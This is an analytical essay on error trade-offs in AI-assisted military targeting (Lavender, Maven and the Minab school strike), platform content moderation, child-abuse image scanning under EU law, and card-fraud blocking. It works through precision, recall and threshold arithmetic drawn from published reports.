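Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, since careless work at one can undo careful work at another. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the building for another, not because anyone had judged an embassy to be a lawful target. Errors also accumulate from stage to stage. If 90% of the people on a list belong there and the location step finds the right person 95% of the time, only about 86% of strikes will be aimed at someone who was correctly listed and correctly located.

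Membership of an enemy force can make someone a lawful target, but a camera or phone record usually shows only signs of membership. A uniform is a good sign, but members of many armed groups do not wear one, so a system has to combine weaker signs. In one of Wolf's illustrations, a person who shows all ten listed features has a 90% chance of belonging to the group, while someone who shows nine has an 80% or 75% chance, depending on which is missing. Somebody must then set a threshold for how probable membership must be before a person counts as a target.

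### One civilian in 100, or half the targets missed

In Wolf's example of that decision, a person who shows every feature on a list has a 99% chance of being a real target, but only half of all real targets show every feature. An army that acts only on full matches wrongly marks one in every 100 people it marks and misses half of the real targets. If it also accepts people who match 90% of the features, it misses fewer targets but marks more civilians.

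The 1 in 100 that Wolf calls a rate of false positives is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, which is one minus precision. The false positive rate, the share of all assessed civilians who were marked, would be far smaller.

Wolf does not put numbers on the looser rule. Suppose there are 1,000 real targets, and that the looser rule finds 800 of them with 90% precision:

| | Full match only | 90% match |
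|---|---|---|
| Real targets marked | 500 | 800 |
| Real targets missed | 500 | 200 |
| Civilians marked | 5 | 89 |
| Civilians as a share of those marked | 1% | 10% |

The 10% is an average over everyone on the list. Of the 384 people the looser rule adds, 84 (22%) are civilians. A commander who adopts the looser rule accepts marking those 84 civilians in order to mark 300 more targets, and so treats missing a target as at least 0.28 times as bad as marking a civilian.

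The same reasoning determines which precautions are feasible. Suppose a slower set of features would halve the number of mistakes. If 20 in every 100 people marked are civilians, using the slower features would spare 10 of them. If only one in 100 is a civilian, it would spare one person for every 200 marked. The delay sets the army back equally in both cases, so the law may require the slower features for the less accurate system but not for the more accurate one. An army can't make this comparison without knowing how often its system is wrong, so Wolf treats measuring that as the first precaution in choosing the features.

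### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an article by Yuval Abraham about Lavender, a system that Israeli forces had reportedly used in Gaza. The article's sources, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for them in data on most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents, and gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100. These characteristics reportedly included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

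According to the article, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, and the army knew that about 10% of these were errors. Officers spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, because the groups had no known female operatives. On days when they ran short of targets, they lowered the threshold for an attack. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted operators when one reached home.

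The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described its tools as databases that help analysts cross-check intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Wolf notes that Israel has also argued that critics should look at the whole targeting process, in which it verifies targets as it would without AI. Wolf uses the article only to illustrate how such a system might work and does not assume that the article is accurate. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because rules can require an independent examination that officers under pressure finish in 20 seconds. But no public record shows which description fits most strikes.

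### What a 10% error rate means

If 10% of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people. The 10% is again one minus precision, so precision was 90%. Measured against everyone else in Gaza, those 3,700 people give a false positive rate of about 0.16%. A spokesperson could say that the system correctly left 99.8% of civilians alone, and a critic could use the same results to say that it was wrong about one target in ten.

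Neither figure measures how many operatives the system missed. The system would have marked 33,300 operatives correctly, so its recall was 95% if Gaza had 35,000 operatives in all, and just over half if it had 60,000. To estimate recall, the army would have needed to take a sample of known operatives whom it had not used to train the system and count how many scored above the threshold.

The 10% figure also applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. The people officers added on slow days had lower scores, so a larger share of them were probably civilians, as in the table above.

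Wolf describes two ways for a reviewer to catch such errors. The reviewer can check whether the data behind the score makes sense, or can apply a feature that the system has not used. Checking that a target is male is an example of the second, and it can remove women from the list but not male civilians. More thorough checks would have taken longer. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours, which would occupy 100 analysts for nearly three weeks at ten hours a day. Whether that was feasible in the legal sense depends on how many of the 3,700 errors the analysts would have caught and how much the delay would have mattered.

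### When the number of targets comes first

Under the cost formula, a threshold depends only on how bad each error is. A shortage of targets justifies lowering it only if missing a target has become more harmful. If officers did lower the threshold when targets ran short, they were in effect working to a quota.

A quota for new targets makes a system less precise over time, even if the model stays the same and nobody decides that civilians matter less. Suppose planners want 1,000 new names each week and start with the highest scores. The remaining candidates have lower scores, so the threshold must fall each week to fill the list. If 95% of the names were correct in the first week, 80% in the second and 60% in the third, the number of civilians on the weekly list would rise from 50 to 200 and then to 400.

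Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, sees a similar emphasis in the American war against Iran. He says that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with help from the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. The law required a separate verification for each target, so these totals meant a large number of verifications in a short time, though they do not show that anyone lowered a standard of evidence.

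Policy changes can also produce more targets without changing any score. ProPublica reported that the US administration had ended a civilian-protection programme, lowered the level of command that can authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of people whom forces may target. Broader categories change the outcome at Wolf's stage of legal qualification, because some people who previously did not qualify as targets now do. A system's measured precision could therefore improve while its users kill people whom earlier rules would have protected.

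### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175. Iranian state media have put the death toll at 168, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and at 182 (168 children and 14 adults), according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

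The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that it gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Google Earth showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

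The no-strike protection for schools failed here because the database was out of date. It still listed the building as a naval facility, and on that evidence the building was a good target. Preventing the strike would have required newer evidence or a connection between two computer systems.

The problem was broader than one note. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

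There were also safeguards that should have caught an old record. Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence and that staff repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone used it here. If CNN's sources are right, the ignored alerts are the clearest evidence in the case that demand for targets overrode a check.

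The military also had fewer people to check targets. Michigan Public reported cuts of 90% to the teams that help draw up no-strike lists, which cover schools. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which runs the war in Iran, shrank from 10 people to one. At 1,000 targets a day, one person spending a minute on each would need almost 17 hours.

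### Whether AI chose the school

Accounts conflict over AI's role in the strike. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blame human analysts for overlooking subtle changes in satellite images and for either missing public information about the school or failing to record it. Semafor describes this as an error that AI would be unlikely to make.

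Other accounts give AI a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, accepts that AI helped with targeting but believes a person made the final decision. Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) repeats that list, but the article's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI as a cause.

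Reports also differ on what the system's language model did. The Decoder says Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* says Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

Much of this could be true at once. The pseudonymous commentator dolos suggests in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* that the building had probably sat for years in a contingency plan for war with Iran, and that Palantir's software may have retrieved targets that people had already validated. In that case, Maven would have "recommended" the school by repeating an old human mistake. This is a guess, but it fits the reports about the database. The evidence that a stale record caused the strike is much stronger than the evidence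 that a model misjudged the building. AI may still have contributed by letting people prepare so many strikes so quickly that they had less time to question each one.

Official findings have not resolved this. A preliminary military inquiry in March found the United States responsible, according to officials who spoke to The Intercept. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. The Pentagon had not published the results by late October.

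In September, a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out both a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the neighbouring compound. That makes the strike a false positive in the strict sense, because the attackers hit the building they had aimed at and it was not a legitimate target. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

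### Maven in Somalia

A single strike can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate overall. The nearest thing to a broader test is Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars study that The Intercept also published. It goes back to the early years of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that trained computer vision models to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Those models reached US special forces in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after it, using Airwars' records of alleged US strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the counts:

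| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but a difference of that size could arise by chance.

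The study has a more serious problem, which The Intercept acknowledges. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the earlier requirement of near certainty that strikes there would not harm civilians. Because this human decision lowered the threshold at almost the same time as the software appeared, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Comparing strikes with and without AI would be better, but information about which strikes used Maven is classified.

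Civilian deaths per strike would be an imperfect measure even without these problems. The count includes both people who died near a lawful target and people the attackers mistook for one, but only the second group are false positives. Shabibi concludes only that the records contain no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and they do not show that it increased harm either.

One case in the study shows how better detection can lead to a wrongful attack. In 2019, during the raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. If Barakat's account is right,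 the attack was wrongful even though Maven had correctly detected a vehicle. Detecting more vehicles does not help anyone identify the people inside, and each additional detection gives a commander another chance to misjudge who they are.

### How AI could reduce civilian harm

Wolf points out that there is no intrinsic reason for AI to mark more civilians as targets than people do. Human analysts get tired, carry old assumptions forward and, in Minab, looked at the same building several times without correcting its record. If a system that uses AI makes fewer such errors while finding the same share of real targets, the duty to take feasible precautions would favour using it.

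The most promising use may be to look for reasons not to strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful targets for human review. As with the tools that CNA suggests for recognising aid sites, high recall here helps to exclude targets. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes 10 protected sites by mistake, and the tool catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Analysts would have to review about 59 targets to remove nine of the 10 sites. At an hour each, that is a day's work for six people. Because a miss may kill a school full of children and a false alarm takes only an hour to review, it would make sense to set the tool's threshold for flagging very low.

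Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the Minab strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. But alerts in the target-development platform reportedly already provided this kind of check, and they failed because people could ignore them. A flag that blocks a strike until a named officer clears it would offer more protection than one that staff can dismiss, but the delay would mean losing some real targets.

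The published accuracy figures for Maven are less encouraging. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 showing that the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These data are old, and current models may do much better. The 60% figure also does not separate missed objects from ordinary things mistaken for military ones. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets in Ukraine because the rest are camouflaged. Such misses reduce coverage but do not in themselves endanger civilians.

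More precise targeting can still kill more civilians if the number of strikes also rises. An army that hits 500 targets and is wrong about 2% of them makes 10 wrongful strikes. If AI halves the error rate to 1% but the army now hits 1,500 targets, it makes 15. If the army had kept to 500 targets and used the time saved to check them, it would have made five at most.

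## Content moderation: which errors get counted

Social media companies publish far more about their mistakes than armed forces do. In content moderation, a false positive is a wrongful removal, and a false negative is a harmful post that stays online. The published figures cover wrongful removals much better than missed posts. People whose posts are removed can complain, but a harmful post may reach only people who like it, who have little reason to report it.

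### From upload to appeal

When a user uploads a video, software can first compare it with a list of files that reviewers have already banned. If nothing matches, a classifier scores the video. A platform typically removes the highest-scoring videos automatically, sends doubtful ones to human reviewers and publishes the rest. Viewers can report published videos. If a video is removed, its owner can appeal, and a reviewer may restore it.

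Each check can find only some of the errors:

| Check | Wrongful removals it finds | Missed posts it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Human review before removal | Posts the software flagged wrongly, in time to save them | None |
| User reports | None | Those that somebody saw and chose to report |
| Appeals | Those that the owner contests | None |
| Random sample of removed posts | All kinds, in proportion | None |
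| Random sample of posts still up | None | All kinds, in proportion |

Human review can prevent many errors. Each quarter, YouTube's reviewers clear millions of videos that its software flagged, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). But automation can also reduce what reviewers see. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes using language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rule, which means reviewers can't correct the models' mistakes on those posts.

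To estimate recall, a platform needs a random sample of the posts it removed and another of the posts it left up. Suppose it receives a million posts and removes 10,000. A sample of the removals shows that 90% broke the rules, so about 9,000 removals were right. A sample of the 990,000 posts still up shows violations in 0.1%, or about 990 posts. Recall is then 9,000 ÷ 9,990, or about 90%. The second sample takes a lot of reviewing, because reviewers who check 10,000 published posts will find only about 10 violations.

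Meta takes samples of both kinds, but it publishes the results in different units. Its precision figure counts posts, while its figure for missed content, called prevalence, estimates the share of views that go to violating posts. Outsiders can't combine the two to get recall. Prevalence is still useful, since a violent video with a million views probably does more harm than one with three. It is less useful for measuring bullying, because a threat that only its target sees adds a single view.

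Both companies' figures also change when the rules or the labels do. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that the Violative View Rate, YouTube's equivalent of prevalence, rose slightly in 2025 after the company tightened its gambling policy. Videos that had been acceptable now counted as misses.

### Why early detection is not recall

Platforms often report the share of removals that they made before any user complained, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* calls the proactive rate. In 2020, YouTube said that its software had found 95% of the videos it removed, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). The denominator includes only videos that YouTube eventually removed, not harmful videos that nobody found, so the 95% figure doesn't measure recall.

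Suppose users post 100,000 videos that break the rules. The software finds 9,500, users report another 500, and the platform removes all 10,000. The proactive rate is 95% and recall is 10%. If the platform made its report button harder to find, so that only 100 reports came in, the proactive rate would rise to 99% while recall fell to 9.6%.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. These figures are evidence of a large effort, but nobody can calculate from them what share of scam advertisements Meta caught.

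### YouTube relies on software in 2020

When reviewers went home because of Covid-19, YouTube chose to let software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some would be harmless. It could instead have removed only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up.

It removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, by its own account more than double the previous quarter's total. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the numbers for appeals:

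| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals rose by 159,000 from the previous quarter, and reinstatements rose by 120,000. If the earlier kinds of appeal continued at their old rate, about three-quarters of the additional ones succeeded, as one would expect from a lower threshold.

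The number of wrongful removals is much harder to establish. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, which would be the error rate if every owner of a wrongly removed video had appealed. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 5.7 million removals, or half the total, were mistakes. Neither assumption is plausible, because people who know they broke a rule are less likely to appeal, and many innocent people don't appeal either.

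YouTube also gave creators less reason to appeal that quarter. Normally a removal can bring a strike, which stops a creator from posting for a week, and three strikes within 90 days close the channel, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. In 2020 YouTube stopped issuing strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident of a violation. This was kinder to creators, but they probably left more wrongful removals unappealed, and those were not counted as errors.

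YouTube weighed wrongful removals against missed violations differently across policy areas. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Some of the videos it took down showed harmless dares and challenges.

The number of additional harmful videos the policy caught is unknown. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, defended the software by pointing out that 44% of the removed videos had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). Those figures are good evidence of the software's speed but not of its accuracy, because an innocent video removed at once also had no views. YouTube later planned to give human reviewers a larger role again.

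### Meta raises its thresholds in 2025

In January 2025, Meta moved in the opposite direction, announcing that it would keep searching for illegal and severely harmful posts but rely more on user reports for lesser violations. It estimated that one or two of every 10 removals in December 2024, when it was removing millions of posts a day, may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded its action against large spam attacks.

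Meta then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off systems that made too many mistakes and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. These steps all reduce wrongful removals but miss more posts that break the rules. Meta also added new signals to some classifiers, which could reduce both kinds of error.

Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By the summer, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. Part of the fall came from removing less content. Particle.news' *Meta's Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase* reports that worldwide removals dropped from nearly 2.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to about 1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025.

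Mistakes can fall simply because less content is removed, even if precision, the share of removals that are correct, does not rise. Suppose 15% of removals were wrong in late 2024, the middle of Meta's estimate. If removals then fell by a third and mistakes by half, the share of removals that were wrong would fall only to about 11%. This calculation is rough because the removal totals are global and the halving of mistakes applies to the United States, but the result is close to what Meta later published.

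Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the averages at around 91% and 92% by mid-2026. Meta also expresses the 2025 result as less than one wrongful removal per 1,000 pieces of content produced. The mistakes are the same as in the figure of one in 10 removals, but they are divided by a much larger total, as with the two readings of Lavender's errors.

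Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of removed posts, sometimes with two people reviewing each post and a third settling disagreements. This is much better evidence than appeals, because it covers people who never complain. But the average can hide areas with low precision. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that on Facebook, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter and on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If 92% of 300 million spam removals and only half of 10 million violence and incitement removals were correct, overall precision would still be 90.6%. Meta therefore estimates mistakes in each area before adding them up, although its headline precision figure is one average for each platform.

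### What happened to harmful content

Prevalence stayed about the same in most policy areas, which Meta takes as evidence that the change cost little. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the main exception:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
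| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new reviewer training and workflows, which affected labelling |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The reported share roughly tripled in 18 months, but the higher thresholds don't explain all of the increase. Reviewers changed how they labelled the samples in 2025, and in March 2026 Meta said that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence. The best evidence of a trade-off is from the second quarter of 2025, when Meta attributed a further rise directly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. It then took steps to limit the increase, including better enforcement guidance.

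Bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views. Meta attributed this to a spike in March. The change is too small and the explanation is too hard to check to support much of a conclusion either way.

SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, doubts that the stable figures reflect what users see. Meta changed how it assesses hate speech at the same time as it raised its thresholds. If a post no longer counts as a violation, leaving it up is no longer a false negative, so prevalence can stay flat while users see more posts that the old rules would have banned. To separate the two changes, Meta would have to label a 2025 sample under its 2024 rules. Outside researchers can't easily do this because they have no random sample of views or of removed posts.

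People who worry about over-removal had reason to welcome the policy. EFF (2025), the American digital rights group, was encouraged that Meta had recognised the mistakes of automated flagging. It cited reports that some of these had heavily suppressed LGBTQ+ content, and hoped that Meta would relax its restrictions evenly, not only on contested topics in US politics. R Street Institute's *Meta's bet on decentralized moderation could be working* treats the 50% fall in mistakes as a sign of success and notes that Meta now requires greater confidence before removing a post. Neither argument establishes how many additional harmful posts would be acceptable in return for fewer mistakes.

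Better models may ease the trade-off between catching more violations and making fewer mistakes. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, new AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. A change of threshold could not have improved both. Meta also credits language models for a fall in adult nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026. The old systems covered about 80 languages, while the new ones cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, though a worldwide average could still hide poor results in less widely spoken languages.

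### Known and new images of child sexual abuse

Both errors are serious when platforms look for images of child sexual abuse. A missed image may leave a child with an abuser, and a false match may lead police to investigate an innocent family. How often each error happens depends heavily on whether the software is looking for images that people have already identified or for new ones.

Platforms find known abuse images with matching tools such as PhotoDNA. The tool reduces each picture to a hash, a short string of numbers that changes little if someone resizes or compresses the picture, and compares it with a list of hashes from confirmed abuse images. A looser definition of a match catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures with similar hashes. Recall on abuse images that aren't yet on the list is essentially zero.

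Finding new images requires a classifier, and its error rates are much higher. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* cites internal research at ZAC NRW, a German cybercrime prosecution unit, in which classifiers had false positive rates of 5% to 7%. These research systems worked on material that investigators had already seized on reasonable suspicion, so the 5% to 7% is the share of the harmless images in such collections that the classifiers flagged.

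Suppose a classifier has a 6% false positive rate and, for the sake of illustration, 90% recall:

| | Seized devices | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| Images scanned | 100,000 | 100 million |
| New abuse images among them | 10,000 | 100 |
| Abuse images found | 9,000 | 90 |
| Innocent images flagged | 5,400 | 6 million |
| Precision | 62.5% | 0.0015% |

This tool would help an investigator with a seized computer by cutting the number of images to review from 100,000 to 14,400. A messaging company could not use it at this setting because it would raise about 67,000 false alarms for each real find. To reduce false alarms to 1,000, the company would need a false positive rate of 0.001%. Without the classifier's ROC curve, nobody can tell what its recall would be at that rate.

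Recall on new material is also difficult to measure. Internet Policy Review's article draws on 1953 work by the statistician I. J. Good with Alan Turing, which showed how to estimate from a sample how much remains unseen, but not what it is. The estimate assumes that the mix of material stays fixed, but offenders change their behaviour to avoid detection. A test set of seized images therefore cannot show how well a classifier will find kinds of image that police have never collected.

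Other published figures are less useful. *Council of European IT experts CEPIS calls on EU institutions* cites error rates of "up to 20%" for classifiers of images and text. A reader can't do the arithmetic in the table above without knowing whether that is 20% of innocent items, abusive items or flagged items. Meta's reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation rose from over 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to over 2.6 million in the fourth, but the totals do not separate correct reports from mistaken ones, so the rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or more false alarms.

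### The dispute over scanning private messages

In September 2025, more than 500 cryptographers and other researchers argued that scanning hundreds of millions of users with current CSAM detectors would produce unacceptably many false positives and false negatives, for known images as well as new ones (quoted in TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors*). They also warned that minor alterations to an image can defeat the best detectors, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*.

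An academic letter predicted that scanning even one company's messages in the EU would produce millions of errors a day. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* asks what this estimate was based on, since the letter complained of a lack of objective evaluations. It adds that people had made the same prediction about PhotoDNA and that no flood of false positives followed.

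Each side's case is stronger for a different technology. At a billion images a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce a million errors daily, and the German research classifiers had rates at least 50 times higher. PhotoDNA's record is evidence about matching known images, so good or bad, it would not carry over to classifiers. Independent tests at the thresholds companies actually use would resolve more of the disagreement than further open letters.

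Child protection groups put more weight on what goes undetected. In Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026), more than 245 organisations warned of devastating consequences for children as the EU's legal basis for scanning was about to lapse. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint statement calling for a durable legal framework to protect children* (2026) argues that protection can't last if companies lack a clear legal right to look for abuse material. During recent negotiations, Spain's representative said that Spanish civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Such a search proves that a platform fails to detect some material, but it doesn't measure what share.

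Some opponents would object even to a perfect detector. The German Bar Association holds that searching everyone's messages without suspicion violates the rule of law, even if companies do it voluntarily. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the association wants a judge to approve each search, on concrete suspicion against a named person and for known material only. Searching only suspects would also raise the base rate of such material in the messages searched, so a smaller share of alarms would be false.

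### Where EU scanning law stands

EU law protects the confidentiality of messages, so companies need an exemption to scan them. On 26 March 2026, the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending a temporary exemption from 2021 (eucrim, *CSAM Regulation*), and the exemption lapsed on 3 April. On 23 July, EU governments approved a replacement that lasts until 3 April 2028 (CADE, *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, 2026). Companies may again choose to look for abuse images and for grooming, in which adults approach children for sex, but not in end-to-end encrypted messages.

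The EU was still negotiating permanent rules on voluntary scanning on 2 December 2026. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) sets out the positions reported in a leaked German diplomatic cable. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only searches for known images. Parliament wants searches limited to known material and to specific users, with approval in advance. The broader options could find victims nobody yet knows about, but they rely on the least accurate tools.

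The treatment of encrypted messages is also unsettled. Negotiators had provisionally excluded them, but Reuter reports that Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, has proposed removing their explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow software to check messages on a user's device before they are encrypted. In the post *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports that nearly 600 scientists have signed a new letter against indiscriminate scanning. Negotiators plan to finish on 8 December, though an agreement is far from certain. If they fail, the temporary rules continue.

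### What regulators ask platforms to measure

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language, which could reveal a classifier that works in German but fails in Maltese. Platforms used to file their reports in incompatible formats. Since 1 July 2025 they have had to use a common template, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

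Even with a common template, the numbers are not comparable if companies measure different things, and Article 15 does not itself specify which error to report. A platform might report how often it reverses automated removals on appeal. That error rate excludes violating posts that the platform missed and removals that users did not appeal. The platform could also lower it by making appeals harder.

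The code of practice on illegal content from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has been in force since March 2025. It recommends that certain services match uploads against known abuse images and set the matching tool to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed a similar test for "proactive technology" aimed at other material, including previously unknown abuse images, fraud and content that promotes suicide. Providers would have to assess whether sufficiently accurate tools exist and, if so, use them. The consultation closed in October 2025, and Ofcom planned to publish its decisions in 2026.

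The proposals set no minimum for precision or recall. One company could choose 99% precision with 40% recall, another 60% precision with 95% recall, and each could argue that its balance suited the harm in question. That flexibility makes sense, because a wrongly hidden advert matters less than a wrongful report to the police. But a regulator can judge the choice only if the company has measured recall, which requires paying people to review a random sample of the content it left up.

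## Fraud blocking: who pays for each error

Blocking a fraudulent card payment saves roughly the amount the thief would have taken. If the bank blocks a genuine payment, the shop loses a sale and the customer has to find another way to pay. Missed fraud and wrongly blocked payments are easier to price than a wrongly removed post, but the losses fall on different people, and whoever sets the threshold for blocking seldom pays for both.

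Email is simpler because the same users suffer both errors, so Gmail's designers could go by what those users preferred. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, describes how the designers accepted a higher error rate on spam (0.1%) than on good email (0.05%) because users would rather delete some spam than miss an important message.

### One payment, several thresholds

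Suppose a shop sells goods online for $100 that cost it $70. If the bank blocks a genuine payment, the bank loses $2 in fees, the shop loses $30 in profit, and the customer loses time and patience worth perhaps $8. If the bank lets a fraudulent payment through and has to refund the cardholder, it loses $100. The shop still makes its $30, so the bank and the shop together lose $70, the cost of the stolen goods.

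The cost formula gives these thresholds:

| Whose costs count | Blocking a genuine payment | Missing a fraud | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, if the bank pays for fraud | $2 | $100 | 2% |
| Bank, shop and customer together | $40 | $70 | 36% |
| Shop, if the shop pays for fraud | $30 | $70 | 30% |
| Bank, if the shop pays for fraud | $2 | $0 | Never block |

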